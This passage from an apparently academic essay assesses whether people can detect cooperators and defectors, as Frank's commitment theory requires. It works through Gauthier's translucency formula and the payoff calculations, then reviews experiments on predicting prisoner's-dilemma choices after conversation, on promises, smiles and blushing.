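But evolution can change the average difference. Manson and colleagues describe a possible arms race in which defectors become more convincing and cooperators more suspicious, so that most pairs cooperate and exploitation is rare. This account is coherent and resembles the stable mixture that Frank gets from costly scrutiny. Cooperators must keep up with defectors, though, and they often have less to gain from each dealing. If 90 per cent of people are cooperators, a cooperator meets a defector one time in ten. Perfect detection would save him 2 each time, or 0.2 per dealing on average. A defector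 who went from always being detected to never being detected would gain 4 nine times out of ten, or 3.6 per dealing. Detection becomes more valuable as defectors multiply, but the defector has more to gain per dealing as long as cooperators make up over a third of the population.

Real observers sometimes judge better than chance, as *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) confirmed for games that the players knew about beforehand. But Manson and colleagues state that guilt and similar emotions, even combined with accurate prediction, cannot prevent unconditional defectors from invading. They take this from *Altruists with Green Beards* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2005), which examined experiments in which people talked face to face, could make promises, and then played a prisoner's dilemma. The subjects predicted their partners' choices better than chance, but the selfish subjects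 earned more than the conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect their partner to do so.

A calculation shows how both can be true. With the payoffs 6, 4, 2 and 0, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises his partner's by 4. Suppose that half of people are conditional cooperators and half are selfish, and that a conditional cooperator judges his partner correctly 70 per cent of the time, whichever type the partner is. He cooperates in half of his dealings, which lowers his average payoff by 1. His partners cooperate with him 35 per cent of the time, but with a selfish person only 15 per cent of the time. That difference of 20 percentage points raises his average payoff by only 0.8, so he averages 2.4 and the selfish player 2.6. Their averages would be equal only if the judgements were right 75 per cent of the time.

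Henrich (2004) shows that every solution to the evolution of altruism, whether through kinship, reciprocity or group selection, works only to the degree that being an altruist predicts having altruistic partners. If defectors can fake the signal perfectly, altruists are no more likely than defectors to have such partners. Even defectors who fake it imperfectly do better than honest people once the extra cooperation that honest people receive is worth less than the cooperation they give.

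Fehr and Fischbacher also doubt that successful prediction reveals a visible trait. Conditional cooperators are predictable because their choices depend on what they expect. If two of them promise each other to cooperate and believe it, both will cooperate and both will have predicted correctly, even if neither could have picked a cooperator out of a crowd. Frank (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal, recalling his rule that economists may add tastes to the model of self-interest only if they can plausibly show that those tastes do not hamper people in acquiring resources under competition. By that rule, the selfish subjects' higher earnings are a serious problem for his theory, but not a decisive one, because earnings from a few laboratory games are a poor measure of how well a disposition does over a lifetime. Still, the theory holds only if cooperators earn at least as much as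 defectors in some setting, and above-chance prediction does not establish that they do.

### Gauthier's translucent agents

The philosopher David Gauthier reached a similar condition in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) by asking whether a rational person would choose to become a cooperator. His "constrained maximizer" cooperates with people he expects to cooperate in return, while his "straightforward maximizer" takes the larger payoff whenever he can. These correspond to a conditional cooperator and a defector.

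Cooperating would be advantageous if people were transparent but not if they were opaque, for the same reasons as in Frank's model. Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions more accurately than by guessing, but not with certainty.

He put the payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. A defector who exploits a cooperator gets 1, and the cooperator gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets u2, and if neither does, each gets a smaller payoff, u1. Let r be the share of cooperators in the population. When two cooperators meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise neither cooperates. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector exploits him with probability q, and otherwise neither cooperates.

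A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability r and a defector with probability 1 − r. He therefore expects

r[p·u2 + (1 − p)·u1] + (1 − r)(1 − q)·u1 = u1 + r·p·(u2 − u1) − (1 − r)·q·u1

He starts from u1, gains whenever he and another cooperator recognise each other, and loses u1 whenever a defector exploits him. A defector gets more than u1 only when he exploits a cooperator, so he expects

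r[q + (1 − q)·u1] + (1 − r)·u1 = u1 + r·q·(1 − u1)

The cooperator does better if r·p·(u2 − u1) is greater than (1 − r)·q·u1 + r·q·(1 − u1). Dividing both sides by r·q·(u2 − u1) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u1)/(u2 − u1) + (1 − r)·u1/[r(u2 − u1)]

The first term compares what a defector gains by exploiting someone with what a cooperator gains from mutual cooperation. The second covers the cooperator's losses to defectors, and it grows as cooperators become rarer.

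Dividing the payoffs 6, 4, 2 and 0 by 6 gives u1 = 1/3 and u2 = 2/3, and the condition simplifies to p/q > 1 + 1/r. If half of the population cooperates, p/q must exceed 3. This matches the break-even accuracy of 75 per cent in the earlier example, since 75 divided by 25 is 3. At this threshold, cooperators who recognise each other 60 per cent of the time must avoid exploitation in more than 80 per cent of their meetings with defectors. The ratio must exceed 11 when one person in ten cooperates, and 2 even when almost everyone does.

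Gauthier concluded that people who mean to cooperate must develop their ability to read others, because they benefit from their disposition only if they can. But defectors have just as much reason to practise passing as cooperators. If cooperators cannot tell them from other cooperators, p is no greater than q. Since the first term on the right of his formula is always greater than 1, cooperating then fails however many cooperators there are. The formula gives exactly how much translucency cooperation requires, but Gauthier takes p and q as given, so he does not explain why defectors would remain translucent.

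### Whether Frank inherits Gauthier's faults

Gauthier's theory of constrained maximization has another problem, unrelated to faking. In *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) endorse Binmore's 1994 criticism and conclude that nobody can make consistent mathematical sense of games in which players may be constrained maximizers. They argue that Frank's theory is at bottom a version of constrained maximization, so it fails too.

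In game theory, payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about. If a player prefers to cooperate with a partner who cooperates, doing so must give him a higher payoff than cheating, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. If cheating gives him the higher payoff, he prefers to cheat, and it makes no sense to say that he would rationally cooperate. A player who could bind himself beforehand, where the other player could see it, would be playing a larger game that includes the act of binding.

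Frank replied the same year with *In Defense of Sincerity Detection*. The rule about tastes that he restated in 2005 also suggests how to answer the charge, because it distinguishes what people want from the resources they acquire. Suppose that the numbers 6, 4, 2 and 0 are amounts of money or food, and that a player's guilt over cheating a cooperator feels as bad as losing 3. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 4 to him and cheating is worth 3, so he prefers to cooperate. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0 and defecting is worth 2, so he defects. Natural selection still acts on the material payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 0. We can therefore use players' preferences to predict what they do and their material payoffs to predict whose disposition spreads, without contradiction.

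This defence works better for Frank than for Gauthier. Frank wants to explain why people have a conscience, so he can allow them to act on it. Gauthier cannot appeal to guilt, because he wants to persuade someone who cares only about his own payoffs that cooperating is rational. Ross and Dumouchel are right that Frank's wording often suggests the comparison with Gauthier, but the evolutionary version of Frank's theory does not depend on constrained maximization.

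They accept part of Frank's theory, agreeing that emotions can serve as commitment devices in assurance games, where each player prefers to cooperate if the other does. The guilt-ridden players just described are in such a game. Two of them do best by cooperating with each other, but either would defect if he expected the other to, so each needs some sign of what the other will do.

Ross and Dumouchel also deny that an emotion is an inner state. They regard it as a social signal whose meaning depends on cultural conventions and whose function is to help people agree on which game they are playing. For example, if someone helps a friend move house and looks hurt when offered cash, both understand that they are exchanging favours and not doing business.

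This helps explain many everyday displays, but it does not solve the problem of faking. A person without guilt gains 2 by cheating even when his partner believes they are in an assurance game, and he will pretend to be hurt by an offer of cash if that maintains the belief. The partner still has to find out whose feelings will affect their conduct. This task is easier to describe if feelings are partly inside people, as Frank supposes, than if they exist only in the conventions for displaying them.

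### Preferences that show only some of the time

Economists have since studied the two tables formally. In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya model people who meet at random and play a game. Each person chooses according to his own preferences, which may include guilt or spite, but his material payoff determines how many descendants he has. The model covers cases where players always observe their partner's preferences, never observe them, or observe them with some probability in between.

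When players always observe each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, meaning that no other strategy would earn everyone more if everyone adopted it. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, the efficient outcome is mutual cooperation. When players never observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be an equilibrium of the material game, meaning that no player could earn more by changing only his own action. That equilibrium is mutual defection, as in Frank's model when the two types look alike. Dekel and his colleagues find that, for outcomes in which players do not randomise, these conclusions largely hold when players observe preferences almost always or almost never.

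Visibility starts to protect cooperation when people can detect a defector roughly half the time. Suppose that everyone cooperates unless he sees that his partner is a defector, and that he detects a defector with probability p. (This p is the chance of seeing a partner's preferences, not Gauthier's chance of mutual recognition.) Cooperators earn 4 from each other. A rare defector earns 2 when his partner detects him and 6 otherwise, for an average of 6 − 4p, which is less than 4 if p is above one half.

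Even a tiny probability of observing preferences may destabilise an inefficient equilibrium that is stable when players never observe them. For example, a few newcomers might enter a population of defectors and cooperate only when they recognise one of their own. Against defectors they earn 2, like everyone else. When two newcomers meet, each cooperates with probability p, so on average each loses 2p by cooperating and gains 4p from the other's cooperation, for a total of 2 + 2p. If p is one in a hundred, they earn 2.02, which is enough to let them spread. Rare cooperators can therefore get started even if they seldom recognise each other, provided that they never cooperate with people they do not recognise.

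All of this assumes that a player who observes his partner sees the partner's preferences directly. Suppose instead that he sees only a sign of them, and that one player among the newcomers gives off their sign but never cooperates. This player gives up nothing, receives the newcomers' cooperation with probability p, and averages 2 + 4p, which is more than they do. The model of Dekel and his colleagues rules him out, because anyone who observed him would see that his preferences were different.

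## Predicting a stranger's choice after a conversation

Frank's theory requires people to recognise a cooperator whose past they know nothing about. Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can do this in an experiment published in 1993 as *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*. They put 99 students in groups of three strangers and told them that each would play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the others. The groups then talked for 30 minutes and were free to promise to cooperate. Economists call such promises cheap talk because making them didn't affect the payoffs and nobody was bound by them. Each student then chose whether to cooperate with each partner and predicted that partner's choice, which gave 198 predictions.

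A player who defected against a cooperator got $3, and the cooperator got nothing. Each player got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. These payoffs are half the 6, 4, 2 and 0 from the earlier sections, so we can use the results directly in the model.

In a very similar experiment, reported in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) kept choices secret. Each student filled in a form in a separate room and received a single payment, which combined the earnings from both games with a random amount, positive or negative. Students therefore could not work out from their pay what their partners had done.

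In the prediction experiment, students cooperated in 146 of the 198 choices and defected in 52.

| | Partner cooperated | Partner defected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted cooperation | 130 | 31 | 161 |
| Predicted defection | 16 | 21 | 37 |
| Total | 146 | 52 | 198 |

The students defected 26.3 per cent of the time but predicted defection only 18.7 per cent of the time. Their 37 predictions of defection were right 56.8 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 26.3 per cent for random guesses. Their predictions of cooperation were right 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 73.7 per cent. Overall, they made 151 correct predictions, when about 128 would be expected by chance. Frank and his co-authors put the probability of getting such a result by luck at less than one in a thousand.

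However, someone who always predicted cooperation would have been right 146 times, almost as often as the students. The 37 predictions of defection therefore show most of what the students learned from talking.

### What the predictions are worth

With payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 0, a cooperator in this population who trusts everyone averages 2.95. If he can earn 2 alone by refusing a partner, and he refuses the 37 people whom the students expected to defect, he averages 3.00. He gains only 0.05 because 16 of the 37 would have cooperated, so he would have earned an average of 1.73 by playing with someone from that group, close to the 2 he earns alone.

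The same predictions are worth more when not playing pays better. Orbell et al. (1994) consider prisoner's dilemmas in which not playing pays more than mutual defection but less than mutual cooperation. If not playing pays 3 here, a cooperator who cannot predict who will cooperate should never play, because playing with everyone averages 2.95. If he plays only with people he expects to cooperate, he averages 3.19.

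Now suppose that all cooperators, not just this one, can refuse, that they judge as well as the students did, and that staying out again pays 2. A cooperator then accepts 89 per cent of other cooperators and 60 per cent of defectors, while defectors accept everyone. Cooperators average 2.86 and defectors 3.76, compared with 2.95 and 4.95 without refusals. Refusing cuts the defectors' lead by more than half, but only by lowering the defectors' earnings. Cooperators also earn slightly less, because they sometimes turn each other away.

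We can also apply Gauthier's condition from the previous section to these figures. Two cooperators accept each other with a probability of about 0.79, and a cooperator accepts a defector with a probability of 0.60. The ratio is 1.33, but with 73.7 per cent cooperators it has to exceed 2.36 to meet the condition. Cooperators would need to catch about two defectors in three, and the students caught 21 of 52.

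Letting people search freely for partners would not solve the problem either, because a defector whom one cooperator refused could keep looking until another accepted him, and then earn 6. The experiment supports Frank's claim that people judge character better than chance, but at this level of accuracy defectors would still do better than cooperators.

### Five more experiments

In *Identifying Cooperative Behavior*, Jeannette Brosig (2002) had students talk in pairs for ten minutes and again found predictions better than chance. Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012) also found this in a study mainly about facial expressions. Sparks and colleagues then ran three experiments and combined all six studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical average that gives more weight to more precise studies. The six studies contain 1,368 predictions, all made after a conversation in which people knew the game was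 coming.

They measured accuracy with an odds ratio. Odds are the number of times something happens for each time it does not. The pooled odds ratio was 2.19, so the odds of predicting cooperation were 2.19 times as high for partners who later cooperated as for partners who later defected. For instance, if people expect cooperation from 70 of every 100 defectors, they expect it from about 84 of every 100 cooperators. A ratio of 1 would mean that the predictions were unrelated to the choices. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.34 to 3.57, which excludes 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation of the pooled result.

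The separate results vary a lot. The ratio for the 1993 experiment below comes directly from the counts above, while the other ratios account for each person making several predictions.

| Experiment | People talking together | Minutes | Predictions | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, Gilovich and Regan | 3 | 30 | 198 | 5.5 |
| Brosig | 2 | 10 | 394 | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
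| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 3 or 4 | 25 | 168 | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 3 | 30 | 167 | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 2 or 3 | 10 to 20 | 283 | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |

Study 1 found no predictive accuracy. By the usual measure, about 79 per cent of the variation between the six results reflects real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. The pooled ratio therefore averages over situations in which people predict well and others in which they may be unable to predict at all.

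Sparks and colleagues left out people who openly said they would defect. Their partners always believed them, so including them would have raised the estimate. The analysis did include study 3, in which players learned what their partners had chosen, and without it the pooled ratio falls to 1.99. Some of the students in these studies knew each other, but this probably matters little. The acquaintances in study 1 predicted no better than chance. Those in Brosig's study predicted perfectly, but there were few of them, and leaving them out lowers her ratio only to 2.34.

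The pooled result is worse for Frank's theory than the original one. If cooperators accept 84 per cent of each other and 70 per cent of defectors, two cooperators accept each other about 70 per cent of the time, which is no more often than a cooperator accepts a defector. Gauthier's ratio is then 1, and it has to exceed 2 even when almost everybody cooperates. Being stricter does not help, because at this odds ratio cooperators who refuse more defectors also refuse more of each other.

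Sparks and colleagues also doubt that the students regarded these games as one-shot. Pictures of eyes make people more generous even when nobody is watching, and spending half an hour with students from the same university may similarly make people feel that their choice will have consequences later. Someone who cooperates for that reason does not meet the first of the model's three conditions. His partner may have predicted his choice correctly without having found someone who would be honest against his own interest.

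### Small talk before a surprise game

To imitate an ordinary first meeting, Manson and colleagues recruited 105 students for a study advertised as "Small Talk Among Strangers" and filmed them talking for ten minutes in same-sex groups of three. The students learned only afterwards that they would play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. The payoffs were $9, $6, $3 and $0, in the same proportions as before, and students earned another dollar for each correct prediction.

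Sixty-six per cent of the choices were cooperative. The students correctly predicted 109 of the 206 choices made towards them, when chance would have given 108. They also guessed how the other two had treated each other and got 112 of 206 right, slightly fewer than chance would have given for these guesses.

People who only watched the videos did little better. Seventy viewers who learned only afterwards that a game had followed the conversation got 228 of 409 predictions right. Chance would give 210, and the difference was just short of statistical significance. Their advantage came entirely from people judging the opposite sex. Manson and colleagues had not expected this and think these viewers were probably just paying more attention. Another 35 viewers, who knew about the game while they watched, predicted no better than chance.

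Six people guessed each choice, and they agreed with each other no more often than they would have by chance. This lack of agreement is harder to reconcile with the idea that conscience is visible than their low accuracy is. If some people looked honest, observers should have agreed on which ones did, even if the impression was wrong.

The students seem to have based their predictions on their own behaviour. In 87 per cent of cases, they predicted that a partner would make the same choice they had just made. Because they had already chosen, a student who had defected could feel better about it by deciding that his partner had defected too. He may also have assumed that most people are like himself.

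In one analysis that controlled for the students' own choices, students expected more cooperation from partners who had scored higher on a questionnaire about callousness and manipulation. Manson and colleagues connect this with the superficial charm that psychologists associate with psychopathy. The evidence is limited and comes only from students, but it suggests that people may be especially trusting of some of those most likely to cheat.

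### Four gestures and a robot

A year earlier, David DeSteno and colleagues reported in *Detecting the Trustworthiness of Novel Partners in Economic Exchange* (2012) that people could predict strangers' choices in a surprise game. Subjects talked either face to face or by web chat, then decided how many tokens to give each other. Those who had talked face to face predicted more accurately.

Manson and colleagues recount that DeSteno's team looked for the cause in 12 kinds of behaviour. No single gesture predicted how much people gave, but people gave fewer tokens when they made more of these four gestures in total: crossing their arms, leaning back, touching their hands and touching their face.

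The team then used a humanoid robot to control the gestures exactly. When an operator made the robot perform the four gestures, people expected it to give fewer tokens than when it made other movements. This is good evidence that the gestures affect how people judge a partner, but not that they reveal what a partner will do, because the robot's movements depended on the operator rather than on any disposition to share. An operator could just as easily leave the gestures out, so this sign of trustworthiness is easy to fake, at least for a machine.

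Manson and colleagues obtained DeSteno's detailed instructions and counted the same gestures in their own videos. Students who made more of them were no more likely to defect. The average gesture score was 5.1 for those who defected against both partners and 4.7 for those who cooperated with both, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Observers did not use the gestures in their predictions.

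They suggest several reasons for the failure. In a group of three, someone who leans back may be withdrawing from either of the others or from neither. Their game allowed only two choices, while DeSteno's allowed five and could register smaller differences in generosity. DeSteno's subjects also came from a single pool of students and could learn what their partners had done, so some may have been protecting their reputations.

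The most serious reason for doubt is that DeSteno's team had no theory that singled out the four gestures beforehand. There are 495 ways to choose four behaviours out of 12, and some of these combinations will probably predict giving by luck in a single set of conversations. The robot experiment does not remove this doubt, because it tested only whether people react to the gestures.

### Why the results differ

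An obvious difference is that Manson's students did not know about the game while they were talking. People predict better when the game is announced, even though Sparks and colleagues consider this the harder test because a defector who knows about the game has a reason to appear honest. But announcing the game also lets partners discuss it and watch each other's reactions, while strangers who are just chatting may form impressions that have nothing to do with how the other will play.

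The announcement cannot be the whole explanation, because DeSteno's game was a surprise too. Manson and colleagues mention another surprise game, reported by Kikuchi and colleagues in 1997, in which only people who generally trusted others predicted accurately.

Promises may matter more than the announcement does. In their experiment with economics and other students, Frank and colleagues allowed some groups to make promises and forbade it in others. When promises were allowed, economics students defected 28.6 per cent of the time and other students 25.9 per cent. When promises were forbidden, the rates were 71.8 and 47.3 per cent. Without promises, talking for up to 30 minutes instead of ten lowered defection by only about nine percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Allowing promises lowered it by about 33 points compared with the same ten-minute groups.

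Promises therefore change how people behave as well as what their partners know. A student who promises to cooperate must then either keep or break that promise, and his partner can see him make it. Manson's students made no promises, so their partners lacked this evidence.

Group size does not fully explain why the experiments' results differ. The one experiment in the meta-analysis that found no effect had the largest groups, and Frank and his co-authors thought that small groups help, but their groups of three predicted better than Brosig's pairs. Predictions were not consistently better after longer conversations either, since study 1 found no effect after 25 minutes and Brosig found a clear one after ten.

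The order of the tasks may also matter. Manson's and DeSteno's subjects chose before they predicted, whereas Reed's predicted first. Subjects who have already chosen might shape their predictions to justify their choice. An experiment could easily test this by varying the order while keeping the conversation the same.

### A disposition, an intention or a lie

An observer might predict his partner's choice correctly without seeing the partner's lasting disposition. He might instead notice what his partner intends to do in this particular game, or that his partner is lying about it. In Frank's model, people must be able to see that disposition, because cooperators have to find partners who would be honest with anyone like themselves.

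People do seem to have a lasting tendency to cooperate or defect that a stranger could notice. More than 90 per cent of Manson's students treated both partners alike, as did 78 per cent of the economics students in the experiment by Frank and colleagues. These figures cover only one session, so they may reflect how each student understood the game as much as the student's character. Despite this consistency, nobody who talked to Manson's students could tell the cooperators from the defectors.

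The remaining 22 per cent in the economics experiment cooperated with one partner and defected against the other, after a conversation that included both. An observer who knew only their character could not have predicted both choices. They presumably formed an intention towards each partner that probably depended on what they expected that partner to do. When Frank and colleagues asked students who were not studying economics what they would do if they knew their partner's choice, 34 per cent said they would defect against a cooperator, and 88 per cent (36 of 41) against a defector.

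This fits the point in *Altruists with Green Beards* that conditional cooperators can predict each other without reading character. They still benefit when they agree to cooperate, but Frank's account of evolution requires honest people to find each other, and that benefit does not explain how they would.

In the groups that could make promises, predicting a partner's choice was closer to spotting a liar. Frank and colleagues taped several such conversations, and every student in them promised every partner to cooperate. If the students in the prediction experiment did the same, the promises alone could not have shown who would defect, so something about how people promised, or about the rest of the conversation, must have helped.

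In Frank's theory, guilt gives a liar away. But a person must have some conscience to feel guilty about a promise he means to break. Looking for signs of guilt would therefore catch people whose conscience is too weak to outweigh what they would gain by cheating, and miss people who have no conscience. In a population that relied on these signs, people without a conscience could spread even if cheats who feel guilty were usually caught.

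### Promises for large sums

In these laboratory games, a defector gained a few dollars at most, so even a weak conscience could have been enough to keep someone honest. Television game shows offer similar choices for far more money, and researchers can use recordings to test how well outsiders predict the players' choices.

Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, showed people a prisoner's dilemma from a game show. The viewers estimated how likely each contestant was to cooperate, before and after the contestants talked. On average, their estimates were seven percentage points higher for contestants who cooperated than for those who defected.

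Part of this came from general knowledge. Viewers correctly expected women to cooperate more often than men, and contestants who volunteered a promise to cooperate more often than those who did not. The pattern among women is little help in predicting whether a particular woman will cooperate. However, when the host asked a contestant for a promise, viewers could to some extent tell true promises from false ones. This is closer to what Frank has in mind, because contestants can hardly refuse the host's request, so the promise itself reveals little.

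Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019), in *Malleable Lies*, studied what contestants said on the British programme *Golden Balls*. Two finalists each chose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. A contestant whose opponent stole got nothing either way, so the game is a slightly weaker version of the prisoner's dilemma.

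The researchers classified statements by whether they promised to split explicitly or only implied it, and by whether they attached a condition. Contestants who hinted or added conditions were less likely to split. The researchers propose that people who plan to steal still dislike lying, so they prefer words they can later claim were true. For example, someone who said "I came here to split" can tell himself afterwards that he had intended to when he arrived.

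A plain promise is therefore a useful signal, but only while enough defectors are reluctant to lie outright, because a shameless person can make one easily. If contestants learned that partners distrust hints, the least scrupulous could make plain promises instead.

Chen and Houser (2017), in *Promises and Lies*, tested whether people can predict trustworthiness without seeing a face or hearing a voice. Observers read handwritten messages from a trust game and predicted whether the senders would prove trustworthy. They did slightly better than chance because they trusted promises more than empty talk, but they could not tell which promises the senders would keep. The students in the 1993 experiment probably heard promises from nearly everyone and still predicted better than chance. They may have relied on something in a face-to-face promise that is missing on paper.

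## Smiles, blushes and photographs of faces

A conversation includes words, tone of voice, gestures and expressions, so we cannot tell which of them led someone to predict a partner's behavior correctly afterwards. Other researchers have studied the face separately. People control some facial signals much better than others. Almost anyone can smile on purpose, but hardly anyone can blush on purpose. People cannot change the shape of their faces from one moment to the next, but others also cannot tell from that shape what they are feeling.

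### The muscle around the eye

In 1862 the French anatomist Guillaume Duchenne described how a smile of enjoyment differs from a polite one. In both, a muscle in the cheek pulls up the corners of the mouth. In a smile of enjoyment, the ring of muscle around the eye also tightens, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the skin beside the eyes. Psychologists call this tightening the Duchenne marker, and a smile that includes it a Duchenne smile. Many psychologists have believed that people cannot tighten the eye muscle at will, which would mean that a cheat could not fake a Duchenne smile.

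For *Smiles when sharing*, Mehu, Grammer and Dunbar secretly filmed 60 people, each with a friend, and saw more Duchenne smiles when the friends were sharing something than in a control condition. They suggest that such smiles honestly signal altruism because they are "not easy to produce voluntarily", though this allows that some people can do it. According to *Smiling builds trust* (2014), a news report, gifted actors may be able to.

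Posing a Duchenne smile does not seem to require acting talent. In 2009 Eva Krumhuber and Antony Manstead reported an experiment in which some people posed a smile on request and others smiled at something amusing. Duchenne smiles were about equally common in both groups. A posed smile that uses the right muscles can still look false, because viewers also notice features such as its symmetry and how slowly it appears and fades.

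People can also produce a convincing smile indirectly. Centorrino, Djemai and colleagues (2011), in *Smiling is a Costly Signal of Cooperation Opportunities*, give the example of job candidates. Candidates can rarely smile convincingly on demand, so they try to be agreeable and pay close attention to the interviewer until smiling comes naturally. There is some evidence that smiling itself can change how a person feels, which would make this easier. A cheat could also produce a convincing smile by enjoying the company of the person he is about to cheat.

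### Whether people who smile cooperate

The Duchenne marker matters to Frank's theory only if it helps tell cooperators from defectors. Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012) filmed people who could talk freely before playing a prisoner's dilemma, and recorded which facial muscles each player moved. According to Reed and DeScioli's summary, players who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, whether or not their smiles had the Duchenne marker.

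This supports the idea that smiles carry information, but it undermines the usual explanation, which is that cheats cannot tighten the eye muscle. Smiles without that marker still predicted cooperation, even though any defector could have produced them, and apparently many defectors did not.

Defectors may have had little reason to smile more, because players who received more smiles were not clearly more likely to cooperate. Reed and DeScioli suggest that the recipients either doubted the smiles or believed them and took advantage of a cooperative partner. The experiment therefore shows that smiles can be informative when faking them brings little benefit, but in the model they must remain informative even when people act on them.

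The timing of a smile may be harder to fake than the smile itself. *Dynamically engaged smiling predicts cooperation above and beyond* (2018) analyzed conversations between 123 pairs of same-sex strangers who then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Its premise was that smiles are easy to fake, but that smiling at the right moments in response to the other person takes attention and might therefore be an honest signal of cooperative intent. This kind of smiling did predict cooperation. But a cheat can pay attention too, and because he gains more from being trusted than an honest person does, the effort would deter him only if it were much greater for him.

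Even a posed smile in a photograph can win trust. *The value of a smile* reports a trust game in which 120 people each saw a picture of their partner. According to Centorrino and colleagues, players trusted smiling faces 68.3 per cent of the time and unsmiling ones 55 per cent of the time. The pictures showed models who posed with both expressions, so the smiles were not evidence of honesty.

### Better smiles for higher stakes

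To test whether convincing smiles are honest, researchers need to see both the smile and what the smiler does with the money. In *Honest signaling in trust interactions* (2015), Centorrino, Djemaï and colleagues had 84 trustees in Toulouse each film two clips of about 15 seconds to persuade a stranger to send them money. Nobody mentioned smiling to the trustees. In Lyon, 198 senders watched clips, decided whether to send or keep a stake of 4 or 8 euros, and rated how genuine the smiles looked.

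The experimenters tripled the money a sender sent, so a trustee who was sent 4 euros received 12 and could return nothing, the original 4, or half. Senders were more willing to trust people whose smiles they found convincing, and those people returned more money on average.

The smiles were also more convincing when the stakes were higher, which could explain part of the link between smiles and money returned. A trustee who always returns half gives back 6 euros at the lower stake and 12 at the higher one, so better smiles would go with larger repayments even if they were unrelated to character. The working paper concludes that character also matters, because less honest people find it harder to smile convincingly.

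Centorrino and colleagues interpret the effect of the stakes as evidence that a convincing smile takes effort, which people make when the reward is large enough. But this also means that people can improve their smiles when they have more to gain. At the lower stake, a trustee who intends to keep everything gains 12 euros from being trusted, while one who intends to return half gains only 6. For smiles to keep cheats out, cheats would have to find the effort of a convincing smile worse than losing 12 euros, and honest people would have to find it less bad than losing 6.

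Smiles are harder to rely on as signs of honesty when the stakes are higher. Suppose a convincing smile takes effort that a cheat would make only for more than 15 euros. He will not fake one to gain 12 euros, but he will to gain 24. A smile that reliably indicates honesty when people share a taxi fare may therefore fail to do so when they sell a house. The experiment used amounts of 4 and 8 euros, which are much closer to the taxi fare.

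Perhaps observers should pay attention to how openly someone shows his feelings in general. *Emotional Expressivity as a Signal of Cooperation* found that people who behaved more cooperatively showed more emotion when they received unfair offers in an ultimatum game. The paper suggests that expressiveness could be a more reliable signal than positive emotion alone. This fits Frank's view, since a person whose face shows every annoyance would presumably find it hard to hide a plan to cheat. But the study had only 20 participants, and an experienced cheat could hide his plan while showing his other feelings openly.

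### Why people cannot blush at will

A blush appears when small blood vessels under the skin of the face widen and fill with blood. The nerves that control these vessels belong to the system that also regulates heartbeat and sweating. People cannot control this system at will, as they can the muscles of the mouth. An actor might bring on a blush by recalling something shameful, but he would have to feel some of the shame.

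People cannot easily stop a blush either, and many seek drastic remedies such as surgery, according to *Saved by the blush* (Dijk, Koenig and colleagues, 2011). The researchers tested whether a blush restores trust in someone who has just cheated. They did not think it feasible to hire actors who could blush on command, so they used software to colour the cheeks in photographs.

Each participant played two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma online against an opponent they knew was imaginary. Each player got $3 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the other player got nothing. The opponent always cooperated in the first round and defected in the second. Participants then saw a photograph of a woman who looked either neutral or embarrassed, with or without a blush. They decided how much of an imaginary $10 to entrust to her, knowing that the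 amount would triple and that she could return as much or as little as she liked.

Dijk and colleagues excluded 17 of the 327 people who completed the study, who said their answers were inaccurate. They also excluded 114 who had defected before the opponent did, because these people would hardly have seen her defection as a wrong. The remaining 196, mostly female psychology students, entrusted more money to the opponent when she blushed. The effect was small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in how much they gave, and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). Participants also thought a blushing opponent was less likely to defect again, and the evidence for this was stronger (p = 0.004).

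Participants rated several impressions of her from 1 to 7:

| | Neutral, no blush | Neutral, blush | Embarrassed, no blush | Embarrassed, blush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 3.58 | 4.21 | 3.09 | 3.44 |
| Sincerely regretted defecting | 2.71 | 4.37 | 2.25 | 2.35 |
| Only pretended to be ashamed | 3.42 | 2.81 | 3.57 | 3.78 |

The embarrassed look consisted of movements that anyone can make at will, such as pressing the lips together, looking down and touching the face. It included a slight smile, and participants mostly took the look for amusement, which reduced their trust and did her more harm than good. The blush is involuntary, and on a neutral face it made her regret seem much more sincere and participants less inclined to think she was pretending.

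### When a real blush made things worse

Nine years earlier, a study of real blushes had found no such benefit. In *Blushing after a moral transgression in a prisoner's dilemma game*, De Jong, Peters and colleagues (2002) sat pairs of female students face to face for ten rounds. They selected women who almost always preferred an equal split on a questionnaire. They secretly told one woman in each pair to defect in the fourth round and cooperate in all the others, and measured the colour of her cheek with a sensor.

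In the 25 pairs analyzed, the defectors blushed and their partners noticed. The partners' trust fell from 90 to 58 on a 100-point scale, and it fell further when they saw a stronger blush (a correlation of −0.45). Seven of the 25 partners defected in the next round, and the women who had cheated them had blushed no more or less than the other defectors.

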